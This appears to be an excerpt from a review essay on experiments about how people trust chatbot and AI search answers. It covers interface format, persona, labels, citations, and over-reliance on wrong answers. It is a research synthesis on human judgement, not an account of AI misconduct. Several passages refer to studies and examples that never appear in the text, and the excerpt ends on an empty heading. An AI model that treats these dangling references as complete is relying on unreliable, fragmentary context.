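In 2023, Huschens and colleagues showed 606 people images of four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Some people saw the texts in a ChatGPT window, some on a Wikipedia page and some as plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in every layout, and the competence ratings were nearly the same across layouts.

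The ratings were already so high that a layout could do little to raise them. The texts were also uncontroversial and free of major errors. The result shows that a chat window doesn't make ordinary facts noticeably more or less believable, but readers are less certain to believe an opinion in the first place. Huschens and colleagues suggested that future studies include texts that express opinions or evaluative judgments.

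Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, got a different result using answers that contained factual errors or contradictions for half the topics. Across two experiments, 1,222 people saw the same information as either a Wikipedia-style page, a video of ChatGPT typing its answer, or a presentation by Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. One faulty answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it doesn't notice them.

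People found the information more credible when it came from a conversational system than when it was on the encyclopedia page. In the first experiment, their ability to tell accurate answers from faulty ones did not clearly differ between ChatGPT and the encyclopedia, but it was worse with Alexa. In the second, it was worse with ChatGPT than with the encyclopedia. Removing the brand names from half of the second experiment did not change the results, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the reputation of ChatGPT or Wikipedia.

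When Anderl and colleagues asked participants which sources were trustworthy in general, the pattern reversed and online encyclopedias came first. People can therefore believe particular statements more in a format they say they trust less. A survey that only measures whether people trust Google or ChatGPT could miss borrowed authority or get its direction wrong.

Anderl and colleagues think part of the explanation may be a feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, this feeling averaged 3.72 out of 7 for ChatGPT and 2.49 for the encyclopedia, and people who felt it more strongly gave higher credibility ratings. But the researchers didn't vary the feeling separately from the format, so something else about the format could have raised both the feeling and the ratings.

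An Australian experiment from January 2024 did the reverse, changing the words and hiding their source. Researchers asked 199 Americans three obscure questions, including which country exports the most quartz. An unnamed "AI-assistant" recommended an answer, using text from either ChatGPT or a Google featured snippet. Participants gained five cents for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one.

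Trust after the first question averaged 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's text and 4.99 for the snippets. It fell as people learned that some recommendations were wrong, ending at 3.39 for ChatGPT's text and 3.53 for the snippets. People followed the two kinds of recommendation about equally often. ChatGPT's wording had no detectable advantage over an extract from a web page, at least for a few factual questions. Participants didn't know which system had supplied the text, so the experiment can't show whether Google's name or search page would have given the snippets an advantage.

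### False health claims in three formats

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) again used whole-page formats, this time with claims that were plainly true or false. Its 405 participants read four health texts in Polish. The two true ones said that soaking the feet in warm water can help bring down a fever and that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. The two false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts as online articles, as ChatGPT conversations or as forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

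| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no detectable difference to ratings of the true texts. Readers rated the false texts about 0.4 points higher as a chatbot conversation than as an article, and higher still in the forum format. The chat format made people less sceptical of false claims but didn't convince the average reader that they were true, since all the average ratings for false texts were below 3, the neutral midpoint.

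The forum did best, so a text can get this benefit without coming from a machine. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that conversational formats in general make readers less vigilant. But their forum page also had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise, so readers may have thought they were hearing from a doctor. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the chat had no images. The experiment compares three whole pages, so it can't isolate the effect of conversation.

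People who often used chatbots rated the chatbot texts about the same as people who seldom did. This doesn't support the idea that experience protects users from false claims, but the study compared people by their existing habits and included only two false texts. Most of the initial entries came from a university's student participant pool, and 80% of the final sample were women.

### Why the results differ

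Whether the content is true seems to explain much of the disagreement. Huschens and colleagues found no effect of layout with accurate texts, and the same was true of the accurate texts in the Polish study. Layout did make a difference when Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used false claims, and Anderl and colleagues found the strongest effects for faulty answers. Readers who are unsure whether a claim is true may rely more on clues from the page than readers who already recognise it as fact.

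Anderl and colleagues also suggest that the earlier study found no effect because its still images made ChatGPT seem less conversational. Their own videos showed the answer appearing word by word. But the Polish study also used still images and found an effect for false claims, so the format can matter even when readers don't see the answer being typed, though seeing it could make the effect stronger.

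Li and Aral kept the answer on a Google-style page and mainly changed what people believed about its author. Anderl and colleagues changed how the answer was presented, and found the same pattern when they removed brand names. An AI label could slightly reduce belief while a conversational style raises it. A search assistant usually has both, along with citations that raise trust further, so the result for any single feature is a poor guide to the whole product.

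Most participants also only read or listened. They hadn't chosen the questions, except in the study by Ding and colleagues, and they couldn't ask the assistant to explain its answers. Anderl and colleagues expect format to have a stronger effect in real conversations, because people would feel more as though they were dealing with someone. That is plausible, but a real conversation also gives people chances to notice the assistant's mistakes. None of these experiments compared passive reading with interaction while keeping the answer the same.

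An opinion is neither a recognised truth nor a checkable error, so it isn't clear which set of results applies to it. Readers who have never taken the tram can't judge "I'd skip it" from what they know, just as they can't judge an unfamiliar false claim. The format might therefore affect belief in the advice more than belief in the Academy Awards text, but this is an inference from studies of facts.

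### Live ChatGPT against live Google

Letting people use the real products would solve the problem of passive reading but create a more serious one, because the content would change along with the interface. In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to research health questions with ChatGPT and with Google, rephrasing and asking follow-ups until they were satisfied with the answer. Participants trusted ChatGPT significantly more. But ChatGPT wrote them a direct answer without access to the web, while Google gave them pages to look through, and they researched different questions with each product. The difference in trust could come from the setting, the information, the writing or the effort of searching.

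Randomly assigning people to ChatGPT or Google doesn't isolate the effect of the label or interface, because the two products still give people different things to read. The Decoder reported on an experiment in which people trusted ChatGPT and Google Search about equally but thought Google's information was of lower quality. Equal trust might mean that the label and interface have no effect. It could also mean that Google's reputation raised people's trust in answers they thought were worse, which would be a form of borrowed authority.

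*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, shows how much the content can matter. Independent teachers rated responses to 100 real queries without knowing which were AI answers and which were text from one of the top five search results. The search results often didn't answer the query well, and raters marked some as inaccurate because they made unfounded claims. AI text can therefore be rated above search results even when raters don't know the source. Among the teachers who used the system, 72% cited greater trust in AI as a reason for choosing it over search, and part of that trust may reflect answers that suited their questions better.

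Asking people about the products in general avoids differences between answers, but it measures reputation. *A new future of information retrieval?* describes a survey experiment in which people considered Google more functional and reliable than ChatGPT and equally helpful. This fits the idea that a search company's name could give an answer some authority. But Anderl and colleagues' finding about encyclopedias is a reason not to assume that a better reputation makes a particular sentence more believable.

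### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have shown people both an opinion and a fact, each in a search product and in a stand-alone chat. Without all four combinations, nobody can compare how much an opinion gains from appearing in a search product with how much a fact does.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) made part of this comparison for AI answers in general. It measured participants' agreement with the AI before and after they saw its response, in a fact-checking task and an opinion task. The AI was always right about the facts, and on opinions it took the opposite side to the participant half the time. Agreement still rose almost as much on opinions (from 50.0% to 65.2%) as on facts (from 63.3% to 80.0%). The study doesn't show whether either increase would have been larger on a search page.

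Ding and colleagues used ChatGPT to label participants' questions by type and found that answers to fact-based questions earned 0.374 points more trust than other answers. Only some participants saw citations, so one could check whether citations increased trust equally for both kinds of answer, but the published analysis doesn't do this. Even that comparison wouldn't fully isolate how people treat opinions, because participants chose their own questions and a question that isn't fact-based won't always lead to an opinion.

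In Li and Aral's experiment, the AI label significantly reduced trust only for the answer on inflation, and it reduced willingness to share for inflation, vaccines and climate change. It had no significant effect on either measure for any of the five policy disputes. This roughly fits the idea that the "traditional search" label gives more authority to information than to contested judgments. But the answers on inflation and vaccines both contained errors, so the AI label may instead have made readers less forgiving of mistakes. Google had also supplied links for its answers to the policy questions, and the experiment did not establish that those answers were the assistant's own opinions.

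## Experiments that change the assistant's personality

Changing an assistant's personality without changing its words is harder than changing the label on an answer, because a chat persona exists mostly in its wording. Making the persona warmer tends to add compliments, and making it more careful tends to add detail. If people then believe the answer more, the cause could be the personality or the added content. This is probably part of the reason some personality experiments have found much bigger effects than experiments on labels and links.

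### Ten versions of the same answer

*Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026) tested the Big Five, a standard set of five broad personality traits. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer three questions: which five landmarks to visit in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti, and what happens in the film *Song of the Sea*. They then had it rewrite each answer in ten versions, each keeping the facts but written in the manner of a person high or low in one trait.

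Each of the 190 participants saw versions for only one trait. They read screenshots of three exchanges, one each with the high, low and original versions, which were supposedly three different chatbots. After each exchange, they rated how believable, accurate, trustworthy, biased and complete the information was, which gave a credibility score from 1 to 7. Then they rated the chatbot's personality.

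| Trait | High version | Low version | Difference | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (organised, careful) | 5.57 | 3.85 | +1.72 | Yes |
| Agreeableness (kind, modest) | 4.83 | 3.81 | +1.02 | Yes |
| Openness (original, curious) | 4.87 | 5.06 | −0.19 | No |
| Neuroticism (anxious, tense) | 4.58 | 5.20 | −0.62 | Yes |
| Extraversion (sociable, energetic) | 4.71 | 5.34 | −0.63 | Yes |

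Byeon and colleagues had expected extraverted chatbots to be more credible, because people often respond well to outgoing speakers. They suggest that an energetic, highly social manner may instead make users question a chatbot's reliability.

Li and Aral used the same five ratings, and the difference between the conscientious and careless answers is about 19 times the gain they found from adding links. But the wording of the answers varied in this experiment and not in Li and Aral's.

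Comparison with the original answers could have shown whether a trait raises credibility or its opposite lowers it. However, participants didn't consistently place the originals between the high and low versions. For example, they thought the original chatbot was less neurotic than the one designed to be low in neuroticism. Byeon and colleagues therefore compared only the high and low versions. The careless recipe may have lost credibility without the careful one gaining any. Hovland and Weiss faced the same ambiguity with trusted and distrusted authors.

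A second analysis considered all five personality traits together, as each participant perceived them. Each extra point of perceived conscientiousness was associated with 0.443 points more credibility, compared with 0.120 for agreeableness. Each extra point of neuroticism was associated with 0.185 points less. The figure for extraversion was −0.059, which could be due to chance. Part of the agreeable versions' large advantage may therefore come from other traits that changed along with agreeableness.

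This analysis can't show which perception came first. Participants judged the information before they judged the chatbot, so someone who believed the recipe may have then concluded that the chatbot was careful. Byeon and colleagues also include competence in their definition of conscientiousness, and competence is close to what a credibility rating measures.

### What the rewriting added

The highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141. The extra words were useful. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and timings and suggested whole-wheat spaghetti as an alternative, and the conscientious travel answer reminded people to reserve tours in advance. The careless recipe said to boil the pasta until "it's not crunchy". Completeness was one of the five ratings, so participants had good reason to score the conscientious answers higher. Some of the 1.72-point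 difference therefore reflects well-calibrated trust.

The extra detail may have had an effect even though word count had no effect of its own in the second analysis. Some long answers are mostly padding, and perceived conscientiousness may already have captured the benefit of the detail.

The highly neurotic answers added worries at each step of the recipe and questions such as "okay?" and "right?". Byeon and colleagues recommend that designers avoid language suggesting uncertainty. Avoiding it might protect an assistant's credibility even when the assistant has good reason to be unsure. They also warn that someone could use personality to make poor information more believable.

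Changing the tone also introduced opinions. The agreeable answer praised the film's use of Irish mythology in a sentence beginning "It's wonderful how", while the disagreeable answer judged the film more grudgingly. These remarks resemble "I'd skip it" in the tram reply, but participants rated the whole answer, so their ratings don't show whether they agreed that the film was wonderful or whether they thought a reviewer had said so.

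Byeon and colleagues wanted search tasks about knowledge and practical guidance, so they took a list of six question types from earlier research and dropped the three that seek preferences or personal views. That would have excluded "Is the tram worth taking?" The Iceland question still comes close to asking for an opinion, since deciding which landmarks are "must-visit" requires judgment.

In the second analysis, answers about the film's plot scored 0.266 points lower than the others, so participants didn't simply believe facts more than advice. But the film question was the only factual one, so something about that film or its answer could explain the result.

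### Warmth and competence in live chats

People also form impressions of an assistant by talking to it, which screenshots don't allow. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.31 points higher with maximal than with minimal competence. For warmth, the difference was 0.60 points, nearly all of it between minimal and medium warmth.

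Warmth raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.31 points, while competence had no detectable effect on them. A friendly persona can therefore seem much more like a person while gaining only a little trust. The increase in trust from competence may be largely deserved, because a chatbot told to be incompetent will probably give worse answers. The increase from warmth is harder to justify, since a friendly tone doesn't make a statement more accurate.

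Another 57 people talked to versions of the assistant that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the assistant showed that it understood the person's feelings, but appearing to share those feelings made no detectable difference.

The topics ranged from biology to relationship advice. Kadambi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's manner had stronger effects when the topic was personal. But the topic explained little additional variation in the ratings, and no difference between two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this is weak evidence that personality matters more for advice than for facts.

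In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that the best personality depended on the task. Their 26 participants used an extraverted, a conscientious and a neutral assistant, all running on the same model. They planned a holiday in Turkey with one, chose a smartphone with another, and examined a claim about a detox diet with the third. The table shows average scores for trust and willingness to delegate.

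| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking a health claim | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .037), but each average comes from only eight or nine people, and most participants were young men. Participants' comments suggest why the scores differed. Follow-up questions helped with planning a holiday but could be annoying when someone wanted a quick phone recommendation. For the health claim, people wanted evidence and caution.

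The conscientious assistant in this study wrote the shortest replies, averaging 90 words, while the extraverted one averaged 146. In Byeon and colleagues' experiment, however, the conscientious answers were longer than the careless ones. The same trait can produce different text depending on the instructions and the conversation, so a "conscientious" persona may not always gain as much credibility as the detailed answers about spaghetti and Iceland.

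### Seeming human

If warmth makes an assistant seem human, that might lead people to trust it. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of research on chatbot design, cites studies in which the word "I" and emotional language made a model's answers seem more credible and less risky. It also warns that human-like language raises expectations, so mistakes can make users angrier.

*Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans about ChatGPT and Google. Of these, 113 used both every day, while 60 used Google every day and ChatGPT less often. The daily users of both rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.47 in the other group. They also agreed more strongly that it had human-like qualities (3.97 against 3.03). The two groups trusted Google about equally.

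Daily users of both also agreed more that they would prefer ChatGPT because it feels human, even if it sometimes gives incorrect or misleading information. Their average was 3.52, about halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree", compared with 2.72 in the other group. But they were just as willing to accept mistakes in return for ease of use as for human-likeness.

The survey can't show that human-likeness causes trust, because people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more, and frequent use may make it seem more human. The researchers also used only one question to measure trust in each product and one to measure human-likeness. Being willing to tolerate occasional mistakes is different from accepting a particular wrong answer, especially for people who can check the answer on Google.

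The same researchers then tested warmth experimentally in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave the wrong answer to half the questions. Participants agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Both chatbots gave the same wrong answers, so a difference in accuracy can't explain this result. However, the questions had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether warmth also makes people adopt a chatbot's preferences.

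### A friendly and a scientific health assistant

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, included links, which made their assistant more like a real search assistant. Their 57 participants each went through a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health with one of two personas. The Friendly persona used emojis, humour and informal language, while the Scientific persona used statistics, technical terms and references to experts.

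Both personas gave the same information in three replies, one of which contained an error. Each reply linked to an imitation journal page and an imitation popular article, both of which were accurate. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

Degachi and colleagues expected people to see the Scientific persona as more certain, and so to check it less, agree with it more and make more mistakes. The Friendly and Scientific groups didn't differ detectably in how often they agreed with the assistant, how many questions they got right, how satisfied they were or on any measure of trust. On a scale from 3 to 15, perceived competence averaged 11.45 for the Friendly persona and 11.39 for the Scientific one.

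Keeping the facts the same removed one likely cause of the large differences in Byeon and colleagues' experiment. But this experiment averaged fewer than 30 people per persona, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect and doesn't establish that the two personas were equally persuasive.

Two-thirds of the 57 participants clicked no links. The persona didn't significantly affect how many different links people clicked, but Degachi and colleagues report that people loaded source pages more often with the Friendly persona. A few very active participants could have produced this difference, because four people loaded the pages more than 20 times each and the statistical model estimated 18 quantities from 57 people.

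The effect also depended on health literacy, which is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. People with low health literacy clicked more links with the Scientific persona, while those with high health literacy clicked more with the Friendly one. The Scientific persona's technical language may have led people with low health literacy to look for a simpler explanation, and some participants said that this persona was hard to understand. Each literacy group had only 17 to 22 people before the split between personas, so a larger study would need to confirm this pattern.

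When participants explained their true-or-false answers, more than 100 explanations gave facts without naming a source, more than 40 mentioned the chatbot, and fewer than 20 mentioned a link. People may quickly lose interest in where a fact came from once they have it. But the researchers had asked participants to explain their answers, not to identify sources, so someone who just repeated a fact may still have known its source.

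The Friendly persona said that filtered coffee is generally less likely to affect cholesterol than boiled coffee, then added "it's tastier too!". The Scientific persona's equivalent sentence mentioned only the health effect. Asking participants whether the linked pages also said that filtered coffee tastes better would have been a good test of misattribution.

### The same advice from a nurse

A persona can include a job title, which researchers can change without altering the advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) did this with 1,502 American adults in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. Some were told the advice came from a "licensed human nurse", some from an "AI nurse" with special medical training, and others from ChatGPT. The researchers had ChatGPT write all of it, then edited it.

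One scenario was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Participants rated the credibility of the advice from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources could be due to chance. Participants were also somewhat more likely to think the patient should follow the human nurse's advice.

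Calling the AI a nurse therefore brought no general benefit, although specialist labels had helped televisions and online wine sellers in earlier experiments. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's reputation may already be strong enough to match an unfamiliar specialist's. Each participant also saw only one source, so the AI nurse's special training may not have stood out.

People more sceptical of medical care were an exception. They tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and ratings of ChatGPT showed no similar pattern. They may have seen the AI nurse as knowledgeable about medicine but not part of the medical establishment.

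The content of the advice affected credibility ratings about as much as the title did. Advice that fitted common expectations averaged 3.46, compared with 3.12 for accurate but surprising advice. The difference was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort.

Landrum and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't identify the source. This makes sense in a test of whether a known source affects belief, but everyday users may pay less attention to who is advising them, so the title might matter less outside the experiment.

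A third scenario, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, came in neutral, liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning versions. Participants found the conservative version less credible than the other two, whichever source it came from. They also didn't see advice from AI as less politically biased than advice from the human nurse, although the machine heuristic predicts that they would.

### Political opinions with citations

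*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), a short paper in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Annual Meeting*, tested citations on questions where people's values matter. The researchers instructed versions of ChatGPT to answer as a liberal Democrat, a conservative Republican or a moderate independent. The questions covered six divisive topics, including abortion, immigration and gun laws. Answers had either three citations or none.

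Participants read six screenshots without seeing the political instructions. The main analysis used the 66 who described themselves as liberal or conservative, and compared answers that matched their politics with answers from the other side. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the chatbot's performance was 0.55 points higher, and their trust in its morality 0.97 points higher, when its politics matched theirs. They trusted moderate answers about as much as matching ones.

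Citations had no significant effect on either kind of trust, and they didn't significantly help answers that challenged a participant's politics. This may be because citations add authority to facts but do little for an opinion that conflicts with someone's values. People may also distrust the pages that an opposing answer cites.

But the experiment was too small to rule out the modest effects that links have had elsewhere. Its 66 people gave about 400 ratings, while Li and Aral had thousands of participants. The answers could also have mixed facts and opinions, and participants rated their trust in the chatbot without saying which parts they believed. A conservative could trust a liberal chatbot's facts and still reject its view on gun laws.

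### Believing an answer and knowing where it came from

Signs of care and competence have raised belief the most, although the answers that showed them were often better too. Warmth has usually added less, and people didn't trust the Friendly health persona detectably more than the Scientific one. Anxious remarks lowered credibility. High energy lowered it in screenshots but seemed to help when people were planning a holiday. A more human form doesn't necessarily help either. *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that 16 participants trusted health information less from a talking robot than from a text chat using the same model.

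These experiments don't show that people mistake a persona's opinion for a retrieved fact. Byeon and colleagues used answers written by GPT-4, so participants had no retrieved pages to wrongly credit with an opinion. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, all the advice in a conversation had a single source. The health personas and political chatbots did provide links or citations, but the researchers didn't ask participants which sentences they thought came from those sources. The experiments also didn't compare the same persona inside a search engine and in a stand-alone chat, so they can't measure how much authority its opinions gain from the search engine.

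The style that makes an assistant most believable may also make its opinions hardest to recognise. Suppose that both of Degachi and colleagues' personas recommended filtered coffee for its taste. Readers might remember "It's tastier too!" as the chatbot's own opinion, while "Filtered coffee also has a superior taste" sounds more like something from the linked journal page. Source monitoring predicts more misattribution in the second case, because the opinion resembles the sourced statements around it. The conscientious answers in Byeon and colleagues' experiment were similarly impersonal, with no emotional remarks, and they were the most credible of all.

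## Experiments on relying on wrong answers

Most of the experiments so far asked people how much they believed an answer. Researchers can also watch what people do with it. Reliance is easiest to see when the machine is wrong, because anyone who follows it makes a mistake. Psychologists were studying this in flight simulations decades before people could ask chatbots everyday questions.

### Following a machine despite the evidence

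Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias through the 1990s and identified two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

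Across 100 events, the aid did not flag six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which students could have caught by checking the map or gauges. They followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and 23.1% followed all six.

On average, students who had the aid estimated that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

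A search assistant could cause both kinds of error. Suppose its reply leaves out that the tram doesn't run on Mondays, although this is on the operator's page. A visitor who turns up on a Monday has made an omission error. Bringing too little money because the reply gave last year's fare would be a commission error. The same assistant might still save most visitors time.

Telling people to check didn't help much in another experiment, in which 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Some were told to verify every instruction from the aid, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, nor did having a second person. Students followed fewer wrong instructions only when their training also explained omission and commission errors. They then followed an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but made no fewer omission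 errors. The line below many chat windows advising users to check the answer is more like the "Verify" prompt than the training.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. But Skitka's second experiment suggests that the right training can at least reduce commission errors.

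### Measuring reliance

Someone who always obeyed the flight aid would have been right far more often than wrong. Researchers therefore study trust calibration, or how well trust matches performance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes calibration from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity includes whether people trust different parts of a system separately, as when a visitor trusts the fares an assistant gives but not its opinions about tram rides.

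Reliance is easier to count than trust. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that they reject. Suppose two people each ask an assistant 100 yes-or-no questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong for each person. When they reject an answer, they choose the opposite one.

| | Trusting user | Wary user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
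| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Final answers correct | 84 | 74 |

The trusting user accepts twice as many wrong answers but still does better overall, because most of the assistant's answers are right. If the assistant were right only half the time and both users kept the same habits, the trusting user would get 67.5% of the questions right and the wary user 72.5%.

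The wary user is better at telling right answers from wrong ones in either case. They accept 75% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a difference of 45 percentage points, compared with 35 for the trusting user. But wariness also has a drawback. According to *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), researchers have seen people reject a language model's advice and miss improvements it could have given them.

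Both measures count agreement with the assistant, whatever the cause. Someone who already believed a wrong answer counts as over-relying when the assistant repeats it. To find out how much the assistant changed people's answers, a researcher needs a comparison group that answers without it.

### Trust in the order of results

Search engines that only ranked pages still influenced people's choices. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that tracked college students' eye movements as they used Google. Some students saw the results in Google's order, some saw the first two swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. They strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those pages were less relevant. When the order was worse, they examined the results more carefully but still did less well.

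Trust in Google may not be the only reason. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people took longer to search and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low in the first set of results. People who read from the top may settle for something before they reach a better link. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that trust in Google's ranking had weakened but not disappeared.

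A mistake can be harder to notice in an AI answer than in search results, because the answer may not show the original wording or an obvious alternative. Someone who clicks a poor link sees the page itself and can go back to the other results.

### Choosing a vehicle with AI search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, compared the two kinds of search. In spring 2023, they recruited 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles. For each of five pairs of SUVs, participants had to work out which had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing or an AI search tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and showed no sources.

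People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with ordinary search. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four pairs, at 95% and 92%. For the fifth, the researchers picked a vehicle whose cargo space GPT-3.5 often got wrong by giving the figure with the back seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on that pair was 93% with ordinary search but only 47% with the AI tool.

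People relied on the tool more heavily than the 47% suggests. On the fifth pair, the 24 of its 51 users who received accurate information all chose correctly, and the 27 who received inaccurate information all chose wrongly. Over-reliance was therefore 100%, and under-reliance was zero.

How people phrased their questions affected whether they got accurate answers. Most people who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the whole question, while all 11 people who made four or more queries got accurate information. Nobody rephrased a question or rechecked a figure after getting a wrong answer.

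Afterwards, both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, and the people misled by the AI tool apparently didn't realize it. People with the AI tool also enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10 for ordinary search.

The error was hard to catch because it came after four easier comparisons and the tool gave no page to check it against. Search assistants now show sources and use far better models, so they should make such mistakes less often. But a plausible mistake can be just as hard to notice when it is rare, and a long run of good answers gives people less reason to look for one.

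Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a colour-coded warning with 120 people, who made three similar choices using an older model, GPT-3. Some participants saw colours on the measurements in its answers. Green marked numbers the model had given a probability above 50% as it wrote, and red marked the rest. On the last choice, which the researchers designed to produce an error, 26% of people were right without colours, 53% with red only, and 58% with both colours.

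The colours led people to ask again. Among people who first asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 in the coloured groups made a useful follow-up query on the last choice, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous one. Without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up on either choice. Li and Aral found that orange highlighting on its own made people trust an answer less. In this smaller experiment, average reliability ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.8 with red highlighting alone, but that could be chance, and the effect on people's opinion of the tool was far less clear than the effect on what they did.

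### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and sources help people avoid wrong answers. They first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

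In the main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw replies from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. An explanation here means details that support the answer, whether or not the model used them to reach it.

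| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When Theta's answers were shown alone, people agreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Many participants would probably have given the same wrong answers without Theta, so 78.2% overstates its influence.

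Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but more than two-thirds of people who saw a wrong answer with links still agreed with it.

This is more encouraging than the earlier experiments, in which people trusted answers with an invalid or random citation about as much as answers with no citations, or more. One reason may be that Theta's links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Another may be that Kim and colleagues recorded people's choices as well as their ratings. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised the average rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though fewer people agreed with the answer. Ratings alone could have suggested that the links made the errors more persuasive.

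Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people clicked in 318 of the 1,232 cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%.

As in the study by Ding and colleagues, people chose when to check, so checking may not have caused the difference. Even when people opened a source, 63% of their answers repeated Theta's mistake. They might not have found the relevant sentence, or they might have found it and still preferred Theta's version.

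Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it roughly half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3% of the time. The contradictions occurred only on certain questions, so some of that difference may come from the questions themselves.

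### Chat and search together

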